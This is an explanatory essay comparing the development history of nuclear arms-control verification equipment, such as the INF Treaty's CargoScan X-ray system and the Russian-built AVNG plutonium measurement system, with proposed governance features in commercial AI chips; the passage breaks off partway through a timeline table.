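# How developing nuclear verification devices differs from building governance features into commercial AI chips

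## What is being compared and how development time is measured

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces formal proposals for nuclear inspection back to the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946. Inspectors now use seals, cameras and radiation detectors, and governments watch each other's missile fields by satellite. More recently, researchers have proposed agreements to restrain the training of the most powerful AI models, and chips that would help to show whether states were keeping those agreements.

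Those agreements remain proposals. But if the chips take many years to develop, work on them has to start well before a treaty is in sight. Nuclear verification devices provide the fullest record of how long such equipment takes to develop, but that record is hard to apply to AI chips. Government laboratories have built most of the nuclear devices, a few units at a time, for one treaty or agency, whereas private companies design AI chips, release a new generation about once a year and sell it in large numbers.

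### Devices, hosts and inspectors

A verification device is equipment that helps check whether a party is keeping an agreement. The host is the party whose weapons, materials or computers the device examines, and the inspector is the party that relies on the result. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state acts as host and inspector in turn.

Suppose the host declares that a sealed container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium from a weapon. A radiation detector beside the container could check this, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the detector's full output might also reveal secrets about the item inside. So the device keeps the measurement behind an information barrier, which consists of hardware, software and procedures that let only an agreed answer out. It compares the measurement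 with the threshold and lights a lamp for yes or no.

On the AI side, the comparison concerns accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models, which data centres link by the thousands. A governance feature is a function that reports on or limits how or where such a chip is used, and it can sit in four places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues 20 mechanisms, including examples of all four. One proposal would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip's silicon to stop it working when a cryptographic licence runs out. Another uses firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, to save snapshots of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors can later check what the chip was doing. Software on the server can look for patterns of power use, network traffic and processor activity that are typical of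 AI training. Classifiers of this kind have reached 95% accuracy, though nobody has tested them systematically against users who disguise their work. A separate processor can also sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything that passes in and out.

Development time depends a good deal on where a function is located. Building it into silicon requires a new chip, whereas a vendor can often send new firmware to chips it has already sold. Using a separate processor falls between the two, because engineers can add one to existing servers, but it must first be built and installed.

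### Why one device has to pass two tests

Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, gives the usual definitions. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that a device is safe to use in its facilities and will not leak secrets. Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the device is genuine and gives correct results. (Usage varies. PNNL, a US government laboratory, warns that the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, applies "authentication" to the validity of data and has another term for assurance about equipment.)

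Either test is fairly easy to pass alone, but MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found that passing both at once is difficult. The barrier that hides the host's secrets also hides most of the evidence that would persuade the inspector. Both parties want to be the last to examine the device in private, and either can veto the design. A device that the host has built, checked and sealed may therefore satisfy all the host's security officers but be worthless to the inspector, who sees a green lamp and cannot tell what made it light up.

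Their remedy is as much procedure as engineering. The two parties design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to test at leisure. A host that wanted to cheat would not know which copy to tamper with. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry it out in practice is not well understood.

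Commercial chips fit this scheme poorly in some respects. Under the rule Brotz gives, off-the-shelf equipment counts as the host's if the host was the last to have sole control of it. An accelerator that has spent two years in the host's data centre would therefore count as the host's, whoever designed it. Inspection is also supposed to establish that a device performs the agreed functions and no others, which is hard for a chip with tens of billions of transistors and thousands of commercial uses.

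Once a device runs programs, inspectors also can't settle the question by looking at it, or even by X-raying it. Brotz proposes that they compare each stage of the design with the stage before it, from the written requirements through the circuit diagram to the finished board. When Brotz wrote in 2019, many of the tools for those comparisons were still research topics or did not exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a very similar task among the open problems for AI chips, that of checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code from which engineers produced the layout.

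### Five points in time

The development time of equipment like this depends on which start and end points are chosen, and there are at least five possible points.

1. The need stated: a government, agency or researcher sets out what the device has to do.
2. The first working unit: a prototype does it, perhaps only in a laboratory.
3. The first real use: somebody relies on the device at a working site, for its actual purpose.
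4. Acceptance by both sides: the host has certified the device and the inspector has authenticated it.
5. Wide coverage: the device is in place at most of the sites that matter. For chips the measure is fleet coverage, the share of all installed AI computing power that has the feature.

These stages can be decades apart, and a device may never reach some of them. For example, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Much of that system runs today, and it detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, so the on-site inspections it provides for cannot take place. The development time could therefore be given as about twenty years or as still unfinished, depending on which stage counts as the end.

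Acceptance has its own entry because work on it can take decades. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, describe 30 years of research on the problem, with American expert groups meeting on it from 1999. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a way to confirm the key characteristics of weapons plutonium without revealing secret data. Mayhew and colleagues list lost political momentum and unresolved questions about equipment authentication among the things that held that effort back.

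Development time also depends on the device, so no single figure covers all nuclear verification technologies. In 2023, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed technologies for verifying future nuclear treaties. Officials told GAO that the least intrusive ones were largely proven or already in use. Devices that measure a weapon's radiation signature might need 5 to 10 more years of development, according to HSToday's summary of the review.

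The five points may come in a different order for commercial chips. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already offers cloud customers attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it is running. Ansari, drawing on a study by the research organisation RAND, notes that the H100's security features do not protect the chip against physical attack, the threat a suspicious foreign inspector would worry about. A feature like this could cover much of the world's fleet before any rival state had accepted it. Published forecasts for AI hardware also use different end points. Ansari reports an estimate that separates development from widespread deployment, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a range for new chips that includes the time needed to fill the world's stock.

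Engineers in both fields use technology readiness levels to measure part of the development process. The scale runs from 1, where someone has observed a basic principle, through laboratory tests at around 4, to 9, where the technology works in regular operation. A NASA researcher devised the first version in 1974. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* (2021) appears in a report on nuclear monitoring, and Ansari grades AI mechanisms on a simplified version.

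The technology readiness scale is useful up to about the first real use. It has no step for a rival's consent, and a technology can reach level 9 with a single unit in service. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* gives the example of chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, which went from concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years. A NASA manager called that rise "almost meteoric". Those seven years did not include any time spent convincing an adversary that the technology was not being used to spy on it.

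### How the nuclear comparison entered the AI literature

Earlier writers had drawn general lessons for AI from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was the first close study of verification for this purpose. Nuclear treaties provided more than 50 years of experience and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements, compared with two major ones in the rest of post-war arms control.

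Baker listed the pressures that had shaped nuclear negotiations and picked out those most likely to hinder checks on AI chips: secrecy and security, direct costs, and the lack of precedents and legal authority. For each, Baker asked whether a nuclear verification system had succeeded despite a similar or greater difficulty, and often one had. For example, under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front end of a missile but draped a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the objects inside without learning their technical characteristics.

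The conclusion was optimistic but conditional. "With certain preparations", the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those that nuclear arms control had managed. One preparation was an initial, incomplete system that states could later extend, much as IAEA inspections grew from research reactors in the early years to undeclared sites in the 1990s. The other was a private, secure and acceptably priced way to check chips. The argument therefore assumes the hardware whose development time is in question. It gives grounds for thinking that states could accept such hardware, but much weaker grounds for any view about when they could have it.

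Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the comparison more warily, calling it "methodological, not strategic". Daley argues that AI researchers can learn from arms control how to reason about access, leaks and tolerable doubt, but that some nuclear treaties rested partly on mutual vulnerability, which may have no equivalent in an AI race. Daley admires the two decades of joint testing before the test-ban treaty but says that an AI counterpart must take less time.

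*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the urgency. Computing power keeps growing during a pause in AI development, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed would catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's worked example, a voluntary pause holds through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, so the exact months deserve little weight, but the dependence on monitoring cost seems more robust.

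Politics makes the nuclear dates harder to interpret. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements on a scale of 0 to 100. The 1991 START I treaty scored about 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored higher on average, but political conditions explained the outliers better than danger did. If strong verification depends that much on politics, engineers spent some of the years in a nuclear device's history waiting for diplomats, and a chip programme might or might not have to wait in the same way.

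Another objection to the analogy is physical. Nuclear inspectors measure physical traces, such as radiation or the enrichment of uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace to tell a forbidden computation from a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that AI has no equivalent of physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. This gap is much of the reason for wanting governance features, because if the computation leaves no such trace, the hardware has to produce a trustworthy record of it.

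### Differences that could change the timeline

The most obvious difference is volume. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, from the research group Epoch AI. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests has about 300 stations. Large numbers spread the cost of a design and give inspectors plenty of identical units to take apart. But a single flaw, or a back door inserted at the factory, appears in every chip of the production run.

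Treaty engineers have had more design freedom than chip designers because they can start from the agreed requirements and leave everything else out. MacArthur and colleagues ask for minimal functions and for documentation complete enough that an outsider could replicate the device. No chip vendor would willingly publish that much about its main product. A governance feature also has to fit into a chip that customers buy for speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats developing secure designs and getting them adopted in leading chips as separate tasks.

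The release schedule also limits when engineers can add features. Each chip generation has a design freeze, after which they can add no new functions, followed by tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. A feature that misses the freeze is delayed until the next generation, and the chips already sold stay in service without it. New designs come out about once a year, which gives engineers frequent chances to add features but also means the inspector has to authenticate a new design each time.

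Ownership of AI chips is more complicated than ownership of nuclear weapons under inspection, which usually belong to the host state. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them; the rest belonged to Chinese owners, smaller firms and unknown parties. Daley expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to carry out much of any agreement alongside government agencies, each with its own secrets to protect. Certification by the host might therefore mean persuading a ministry and several competing companies.

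Finally, someone has to be willing to pay for the feature. Demand for a nuclear verification device comes from a treaty or an agency. A chip vendor's customers are mostly businesses, which will pay more readily to protect their own data than to let a foreign government check on them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the US government become the customer, through a defence contract that it could compel Nvidia to prioritise. That might well bring forward the first working unit, but it could also delay acceptance, because a rival state would have to authenticate a feature that the Pentagon had paid for.

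## X-ray and neutron equipment for the 1987 missile treaty

The Soviet Union had to accept monitoring equipment that the US government had chosen and paid for, and did so within 28 months of signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which provided for the equipment. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *INF Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), dates the signing to 8 December 1987 and the entry into force to 1 June 1988. The two sides agreed on the details of the equipment only after the treaty entered into force, so the case shows how long hardware can take once a treaty exists.

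### Two missiles that looked alike

The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one warhead. A plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official US history, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25, so inspectors at the gate had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

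*A Status Report on INF Inspections* recounts that the United States insisted on stationing inspectors at the factory. The proposal to let them use imaging equipment came from Soviet negotiators. The treaty also allowed the inspectors to pick eight canisters a year at random and look inside.

The same confusion could arise in the field, because the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Inspectors could not take a railway-sized X-ray machine to each base, so the treaty let them use portable detectors to measure the neutrons coming through the canister wall. Three warheads emit a different pattern of fast neutrons than a single warhead does.

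### How the equipment worked

The X-ray machine at Votkinsk was called CargoScan. Inspectors used a cable to pull a railcar past a fixed X-ray source at about 15 centimetres a second. A narrow vertical beam passed through the car to an array of sensors, which built the image as the car moved. The two governments set out the specifications in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which they signed in Geneva on 21 December 1989. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the difference between the two second stages would span about 28 pixels.

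The memorandum also barred inspectors from imaging most of the missile. They could image only the second stage, with a margin of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that area, they had to leave out a central band 139 centimetres high and record only strips along the top and bottom. The strips showed where the straight sides of the motor casing began to curve, which was enough to determine the stage's length. Soviet staff marked on the railcar where the beam should switch on and off, and attached radiation sensors to check that the inspectors had kept within the marks. If the beam had gone outside them, the inspectors had to erase the image while their hosts watched, and then scan again. These rules largely served the purpose of an information barrier in later devices for measuring plutonium, but they did so mainly by controlling where the beam fell.

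The neutron detector was even simpler because it only had to count neutrons. To get reference measurements, inspectors first chose two SS-20s and two SS-25s from nine of each, and the teams took readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid below each canister, with more along the top and one side. The inspectors then looked inside one canister of each type to confirm what they had measured. On later visits, they took readings at up to ten points below a canister and four along the top, and compared them with the SS-25 reference. If every reading was within 50% of the reference, the missile was accepted as an SS-25. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

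A tolerance of 50% was workable for telling one warhead from three, though it would be useless for measuring a quantity of plutonium. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another chapter of the official history, inspectors could also choose one canister at the base and see inside it, whatever the readings were.

### Mostly catalogue parts

Most entries in the US equipment lists include a manufacturer and model number. Bechtel supplied CargoScan, which used an imaging system from American Science and Engineering and a Varian Linatron 3000 X-ray accelerator. The neutron kit included modified Eberline counters, Hewlett-Packard calculators and ten plastic bags for weather protection. Special design seems to have been needed only for the neutron detector and for adapting CargoScan to the site and to the limits on imaging.

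The treaty involved very few of these devices. The only CargoScan was at Votkinsk. Soviet inspectors likewise monitored a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, but the two sides agreed not to use an imaging system there unless one of them gave notice. The Soviet team used much less equipment in general. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Soviets had four television cameras at Magna while the Americans had 28 at Votkinsk, and that the Soviets measured vehicles against a striped pole while the Americans used an infrared scanner. The United States had to bring three neutron detectors at the start, one of which the Soviet side would buy.

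The memorandum requires the inspecting side to pay for the building that housed its imaging equipment, but gives no price for CargoScan or the detectors.

### Delays and the dispute of March 1990

| Date | Step | Months after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 | The two countries sign the treaty | 0 |
| 1 June 1988 | The treaty enters into force | 6 |
| 2 July 1988 | US inspectors arrive at Votkinsk | 7 |
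| June 1989 | Cameras and infrared scanners are in use there | 18 |
| Summer 1989 | Inspectors take the reference neutron measurements | about 19 |
| 21 December 1989 | The two sides sign the equipment memorandum | 24 |
| January 1990 | Engineers install and test CargoScan's X-ray source | 25 |
| End of March 1990 | Inspectors scan railcars as they leave the plant | nearly 28 |

The parties had given themselves 30 days after the treaty entered into force to agree on portable equipment, including radiation detectors, and six months to make a permanent monitoring system possible at each plant. They did not sign the memorandum until more than 18 months after entry into force, and it included a clause confirming that installation could happen after the first six months.

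Construction and paperwork took much of the time. Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, while Soviet engineers laid foundations, built a rail spur and put up a shielding wall. The modules were in place by mid-November 1989. The X-ray source was installed last, and US experts declared the system ready in January 1990.

In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety arrangements. The US site commander replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the system and its procedures. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out, and the Soviet side refused to let it go through the scanner. Americans watched the car constantly until 9 March, when plant officials removed it. Inspectors were able to look inside the missile's canister, but two more missiles left that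 day without a scan.

US Secretary of State James Baker then protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Lifflander (2015), writing in the Moscow Times, calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty and attributes it to disagreement over whether the machine was ready. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operational changes to meet the Soviet concerns. CargoScan could still do everything the memorandum allowed, and it was in use by the end of the month.

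The dispute over certification therefore delayed CargoScan by only about two months, though in the American view the machine already worked. Authentication was much less of a problem, since the inspectors had supplied the machine, operated it and lived beside it.

The neutron detectors raised both questions, because they stayed in Soviet territory between inspections. The Soviet side chose and bought one of the first three units, and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the design. The other two went into sealed containers in a room that neither side could enter alone. Before an inspection, the US team checked the seals and tested the detectors. The arrangement resembles the one MacArthur and colleagues recommended more than 20 years later, although here the host chose the copy to study.

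### The same detector in later treaties

INF monitoring at Votkinsk ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), so CargoScan was used under that treaty for at most about 11 years. The neutron equipment stayed in use longer because it served another purpose under later treaties.

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, had different rules for cruise missiles with and without nuclear warheads. Inspectors needed to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and they could again do this by counting neutrons. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* lists a helium-filled detector designed by Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, along with the same model of modified Eberline counter and the same tool kit as under the INF Treaty. Both this document and the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty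 Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* show that a set contained two detectors. The parties could store no more than three sets at each point of entry.

This time the host operated the detector while the inspectors watched. The host took two readings at least ten metres from the object and averaged them to get the background count, B. The threshold for the object was then

T = B + 4√B.

With a background of 225 counts, for example, the threshold would be 285. Random counts like these typically vary by about the square root of their average, or 15 here, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the background, and a non-nuclear object would very rarely exceed it by chance. If the average reading at each of up to four points was no higher than the threshold, the object needed no further inspection. To rule out hidden shielding, the host could also place a small neutron source inside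 the empty container and measure how much of its radiation got out.

The same equipment stayed in use under New START, which entered into force in February 2011. A newer Sandia design was first used in Russia only shortly before February 2018, so the older equipment was in service for more than 20 years. Its replacement had little time in the field. GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) reports that Russia stopped meeting some of its obligations in 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending participation. New START expired in February 2026, and Mayhew and colleagues note that nothing has replaced it.

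Equipment that stayed in service for a long time suited treaties that specified it by model number. Under the INF memorandum, inspectors could substitute a similar item during repairs only if both sides agreed at the time. A treaty that listed AI accelerators by model number would be out of date within about a year. Negotiators would probably have to specify functions and tests instead.

### Why the hardware came quickly

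Twenty-eight months is short compared with the 5 to 10 more years that officials told GAO some warhead-measuring devices might need, but it covers only adaptation, shipping, construction and negotiation. It excludes the earlier work on X-ray accelerators and radiation counters that companies already sold. For AI chips, the fair comparison is with a function that a vendor already sells and has to adapt for inspectors, not one that exists only as a research proposal.

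The measurements also required little precision. Inspectors needed to detect a difference of 20 centimetres or roughly count the arriving neutrons, and they could check the result by opening a canister. The host could see which part of the missile the X-rays had reached. Neither check has an easy equivalent for a computation.

The layout of the Votkinsk plant also helped. It had one gate for large loads, with one railway line and one road, so a single machine covered every missile that left. Coverage was complete from the machine's first use, which is unlikely to happen with a feature in AI chips. Equipment at the entrance to a data centre would resemble CargoScan more than a function inside each chip would, though data can leave a building in ways that a missile cannot.

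The treaty could operate while CargoScan was delayed. For almost 21 months, inspectors at Votkinsk relied on measuring the railcars and canisters and on their right to open a few of them. Meanwhile, the destruction of banned missiles went ahead elsewhere. An AI agreement could also begin with cruder methods, such as counting chips and metering electricity. These would indicate how much computing a site could do but be much weaker evidence of whether it was training a forbidden model.

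## The AVNG plutonium measurement system, 1996 to 2009

The AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) had to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the exact amount or composition, a harder task than that of the INF Treaty equipment, which only had to tell one missile from another. American and Russian scientists demonstrated the AVNG in June 2009, thirteen years after their governments took up the problem. Only one prototype was ever built. The AVNG is a closer precedent than CargoScan for a chip feature that a rival state would have to trust, because it processed secret data, ran software and had to satisfy experts from both countries.

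### Why ordinary instruments revealed too much

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find out how the agency could monitor plutonium removed from the two countries' weapons programmes and confirm that it stayed out. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, credits Russia with the original proposal. A joint working group normally met five times a year and dealt with legal and financial questions as well as equipment. Neither country had promised to submit any particular amount of plutonium.

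The IAEA already had instruments that measured plutonium well, and its inspectors knew how to authenticate them. But Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, explain that the same instruments would reveal classified information if used on material from weapons. Gamma rays show the plutonium's composition, and neutrons can be used to work out its mass. The inspectors would also be working for an international agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. As Mayhew points out, the two countries therefore had a treaty obligation to keep the data secret as well as an interest in doing so.

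The experts therefore settled on three attributes, each a true-or-false statement about the material: the container holds plutonium, the plutonium is weapons grade, and its mass exceeds an agreed threshold. An information barrier would withhold everything else.

Deciding whether a barrier is necessary can take a long time. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, argues that the decision should follow from a detailed analysis of what might leak and what harm the leak would do. The AVNG's designers skipped this analysis because both sides assumed that all three attributes were sensitive. Luke thinks that without that assumption, Russia would have kept the Americans out of any discussion of the attributes.

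### Agreeing on the requirements

A team of experts from the three parties started work on the equipment in December 1997. In June 1999, American laboratories presented a first prototype at a workshop in Los Alamos. They had used a mixture of methods to stimulate discussion. For instance, the neutron analyser ran the IAEA's standard software on a desktop computer, while the gamma-ray analyser ran a minimal program on a much smaller machine. According to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012), nobody certified or authenticated this prototype. After seeing it, the parties asked their experts to write detailed requirements.

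In August 2000, American laboratories demonstrated a second prototype to a Russian delegation by measuring a US nuclear weapon component and unclassified plutonium. The system checked six attributes in about an hour, including the plutonium's age and whether the object was symmetrical. US authorities had certified it for use at the site. The project was not part of the Trilateral Initiative, though many of the same people worked on both.

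Both prototypes also had intermittent faults that occurred only when the information barrier was closed and engineers could not see what was happening. Langner and colleagues report that the teams spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest a private display of error codes for the host, with a one-way connection so that the host could not use it to interfere with the measurement.

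By 2001, the three parties had provisionally agreed on general requirements and a functional specification. They had not yet set the mass threshold, which they expected to vary with the plutonium in each store. On 30 November 2001, a contract to develop, test, certify and demonstrate the system was signed in Vienna. Los Alamos was the American partner, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built the system.

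In 2002, shortly after the contract was signed, the American and Russian leadership declared that the Trilateral Initiative had completed its task, and the three-way meetings stopped. The parties had not agreed on how to authenticate equipment, who would pay for inspections or what would make the removal of plutonium irreversible. An unofficial estimate put the cost of the whole verification scheme, including equipment, inspectors and travel, at $10 million a year, but Mayhew notes that the parties never agreed on an official figure. Work on the AVNG continued because a separate US–Russian agreement on the safety and security of warheads funded it. However, the instrument no longer had a planned user. The original plan was for the IAEA to use it to inspect Russia's main store of weapons plutonium.

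### How the system reached an answer

The AVNG filled a shielded room about 3.7 metres long, 2.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high, with the radiation detectors in one compartment and the computers in another. Only the operator's panel, with its buttons and red and green lights, was outside. American designers had put their equipment in shielded cabinets, and Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, call the room a novel approach. They add that the Russian system relied more on software to control access to information.

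The operator first had to calibrate the detectors with known radioactive sources and then measure the background with an empty container. The system would not measure plutonium until both steps had succeeded. A hydraulic loader then moved the sealed container into the middle of the neutron detector, and the system tested the three attributes. In *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, Razinkov, Livke and colleagues describe the tests as follows.

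1. Is there plutonium? A germanium detector measured the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies.
2. Is it of weapons grade? The same detector compared the gamma rays from two isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239, in a narrow range of energies. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the ratio of the two had to be below 0.1.
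3. Is there more than 2 kilograms? Around the container stood 164 tubes of helium-3, a gas that reacts with neutrons, set in plastic that slowed the neutrons down. Plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously and releases several neutrons at once. By counting how many neutrons arrived close together, the system could estimate the mass of plutonium-240, and the ratio from the second test then gave the total.

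If m is the mass of plutonium-240 and r is its ratio to plutonium-239, the total mass M is roughly

M ≈ m(1 + 1/r).

For example, one of the test sources contained about 227 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.072. The formula gives 3.4 kilograms, and the certified mass was just under 3.5. Most of the difference comes from other isotopes, which the formula leaves out.

The barrier had to surround the whole calculation because the third answer depended on the mass of plutonium-240 and the ratio, which were both potentially secret. After comparing the results with the thresholds, the computer passed on three yes-or-no answers and deleted the rest. The AVNG had no permanent memory for measurements, and it wiped its working memory if somebody opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop.

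### Features for the host and features for the inspector

In the secure mode, the inspectors would see only the lights. In the open mode, they could also see the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron counts and the calculated values on an external screen. The open mode was for unclassified plutonium of known mass and composition, so inspectors could check that the system's results were correct.

The system's mode depended on the container. Unclassified plutonium came in containers with two grooves cut around the outside, and the system could not enter the open mode unless optical sensors inside the neutron detector found them. This protected the host from an operator's mistake, but it created a problem for the inspector, because a rigged device could use the grooves to detect when it was being tested and give correct results only then.

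The designers dealt with this by using two computers. The control computer read the sensors and ran the lights, while the measurement computer analysed the radiation. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that no information could pass from the control computer to the measurement computer, so the measurement computer could not detect which mode the system was in. Inspectors of AI chips would need a similar safeguard if a chip could distinguish their test programs from ordinary work.

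The safeguard was incomplete because the measurement computer still received the radiation data. A program written to cheat could in principle have recognised a test source from its spectrum, and inspectors would have had to examine the software to rule this out. VNIIEF had adapted the analysis programs from American ones, which presumably helped. But MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2001) warn in *The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the Trilateral Initiative* that a small piece of extra code would be relatively easy to hide in programs of this size.

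MacArthur and colleagues also sort the system's parts by which side needed them. The link that carried results to the lights mainly protected the host, whose secrets might otherwise escape through it. The link that carried commands inwards mainly protected the inspector, because the host's staff would be pressing the buttons and, without a barrier, could have used the same wires to send hidden instructions to the analysers. The outer cabinets reassured the host, and the designers suggested smaller enclosures around the analysis computers, with the inspector's own seals on them, to reassure the inspector.

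The host and the inspectors wanted opposite things from other parts of the design. The IAEA had spent years developing software that helped inspectors diagnose faulty instruments. The host considered these functions unnecessary and thought they could leak information, so the designers removed them. Wiping the memory protected the host but left the inspector with no raw data to examine later.

Commercial parts also affected the two tests differently. Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories built another system, using off-the-shelf equipment wherever possible. Neither side in a treaty would have made the parts, and buyers could choose them at random, so tampering would be difficult. But the system ran on Windows XP, with a script that imitated a person using the keyboard and mouse. White concludes that commercial equipment made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate, since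 such products have many unneeded functions and rarely have an open design. The AVNG used eCos, a simple open-source operating system, and later projects in Britain, Norway and Princeton used much simpler electronics. An AI accelerator has the same drawbacks as Windows, but on a far larger scale.

### Construction at Sarov

By June 2005, VNIIEF had made the main parts and debugged most of the software, according to *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005). But its engineers could not finish installing the system or start testing it until Los Alamos exported the measuring equipment.

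Engineers first built the control electronics from individual components, with more than a hundred lines running to the two computers, and found the result unreliable. They replaced it with commercial modules that each did one well-documented job, which also made it easier for the inspector to see what each part was for.

Testing the AVNG required plutonium sources, and Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, call making them one of the most complicated tasks in the programme. VNIIEF needed unclassified sources on both sides of each threshold, with certified masses and compositions. The Mayak plant in the Urals dissolved spent fuel from two kinds of reactor, extracted the plutonium and produced three mixtures. Analysts measured them between August 2007 and January 2008. According to Livke, Hauck and colleagues, in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification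 for the AVNG*, precise analysis took more labour than any other part of the work.

The table gives the certified values for the four sources, rounded, and the lights that a correct measurement should produce.

| Mass | Ratio | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 994 g | 0.072 | green | green | red |
| 3,477 g | 0.072 | green | green | green |
| 999 g | 0.254 | green | red | red |
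| 2,006 g | 0.107 | green | red | green |

The sources had a shelf life of ten years, so reviving the AVNG now would probably require new sources, or at least new certificates.

### Three days in June 2009

VNIIEF assembled the complete system in 2009 and demonstrated it that June. Mayhew dates the last tests to 2010, the year the laboratories published their results. The AVNG was in a secure area, while the American observers sat in a conference room with a telephone elsewhere on the site. Russian staff took measurements each morning and filmed everything. In the afternoon, the Americans watched the recording and asked questions.

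The observers needed to know that the film was genuine. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how the observers gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's film. They telephoned at times they chose to ask the operators to smile and wave. They also chose which plutonium source came next, and once asked for a calibration with the empty container, which failed as it should have.

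The Russian team measured three of the plutonium sources in the open mode, along with an imitation that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Then they filled in the groove on one container so that the system would treat its contents as classified, and measured it again in the secure mode. Every measurement produced the right lights. The team also opened doors, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and each time the system shut down as designed.

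Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of the fourth source, which would have been the hardest test because its mass was only 0.3% above the threshold. Slides by Livke, Bulatov and colleagues (2010), *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, show that earlier neutron counts with other instruments gave a mass for that source that was off by 4.5%. *Testing the AVNG* reports that the builders had checked the thresholds before the American observers came, but the observers saw only easier cases.

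Russian authorities certified the AVNG for use at the facility, but the Americans did not complete an equivalent authentication. Thron and colleagues claim only that the checks increased the observers' confidence, and Luke calls joint measurements on known plutonium a less than ideal way to authenticate a system. In a fully cooperative design, each side would have built its own copy and the two would have been compared. *The Attribute Measurement Technique* (MacArthur, Langner and colleagues) describes the AVNG as only partly cooperative, and VNIIEF alone built it. The IAEA would also have needed to authenticate the device before using it.

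### Where the thirteen years went

| Period | Approximate length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to December 1997 | 1 year or more | The parties set up the Trilateral Initiative |
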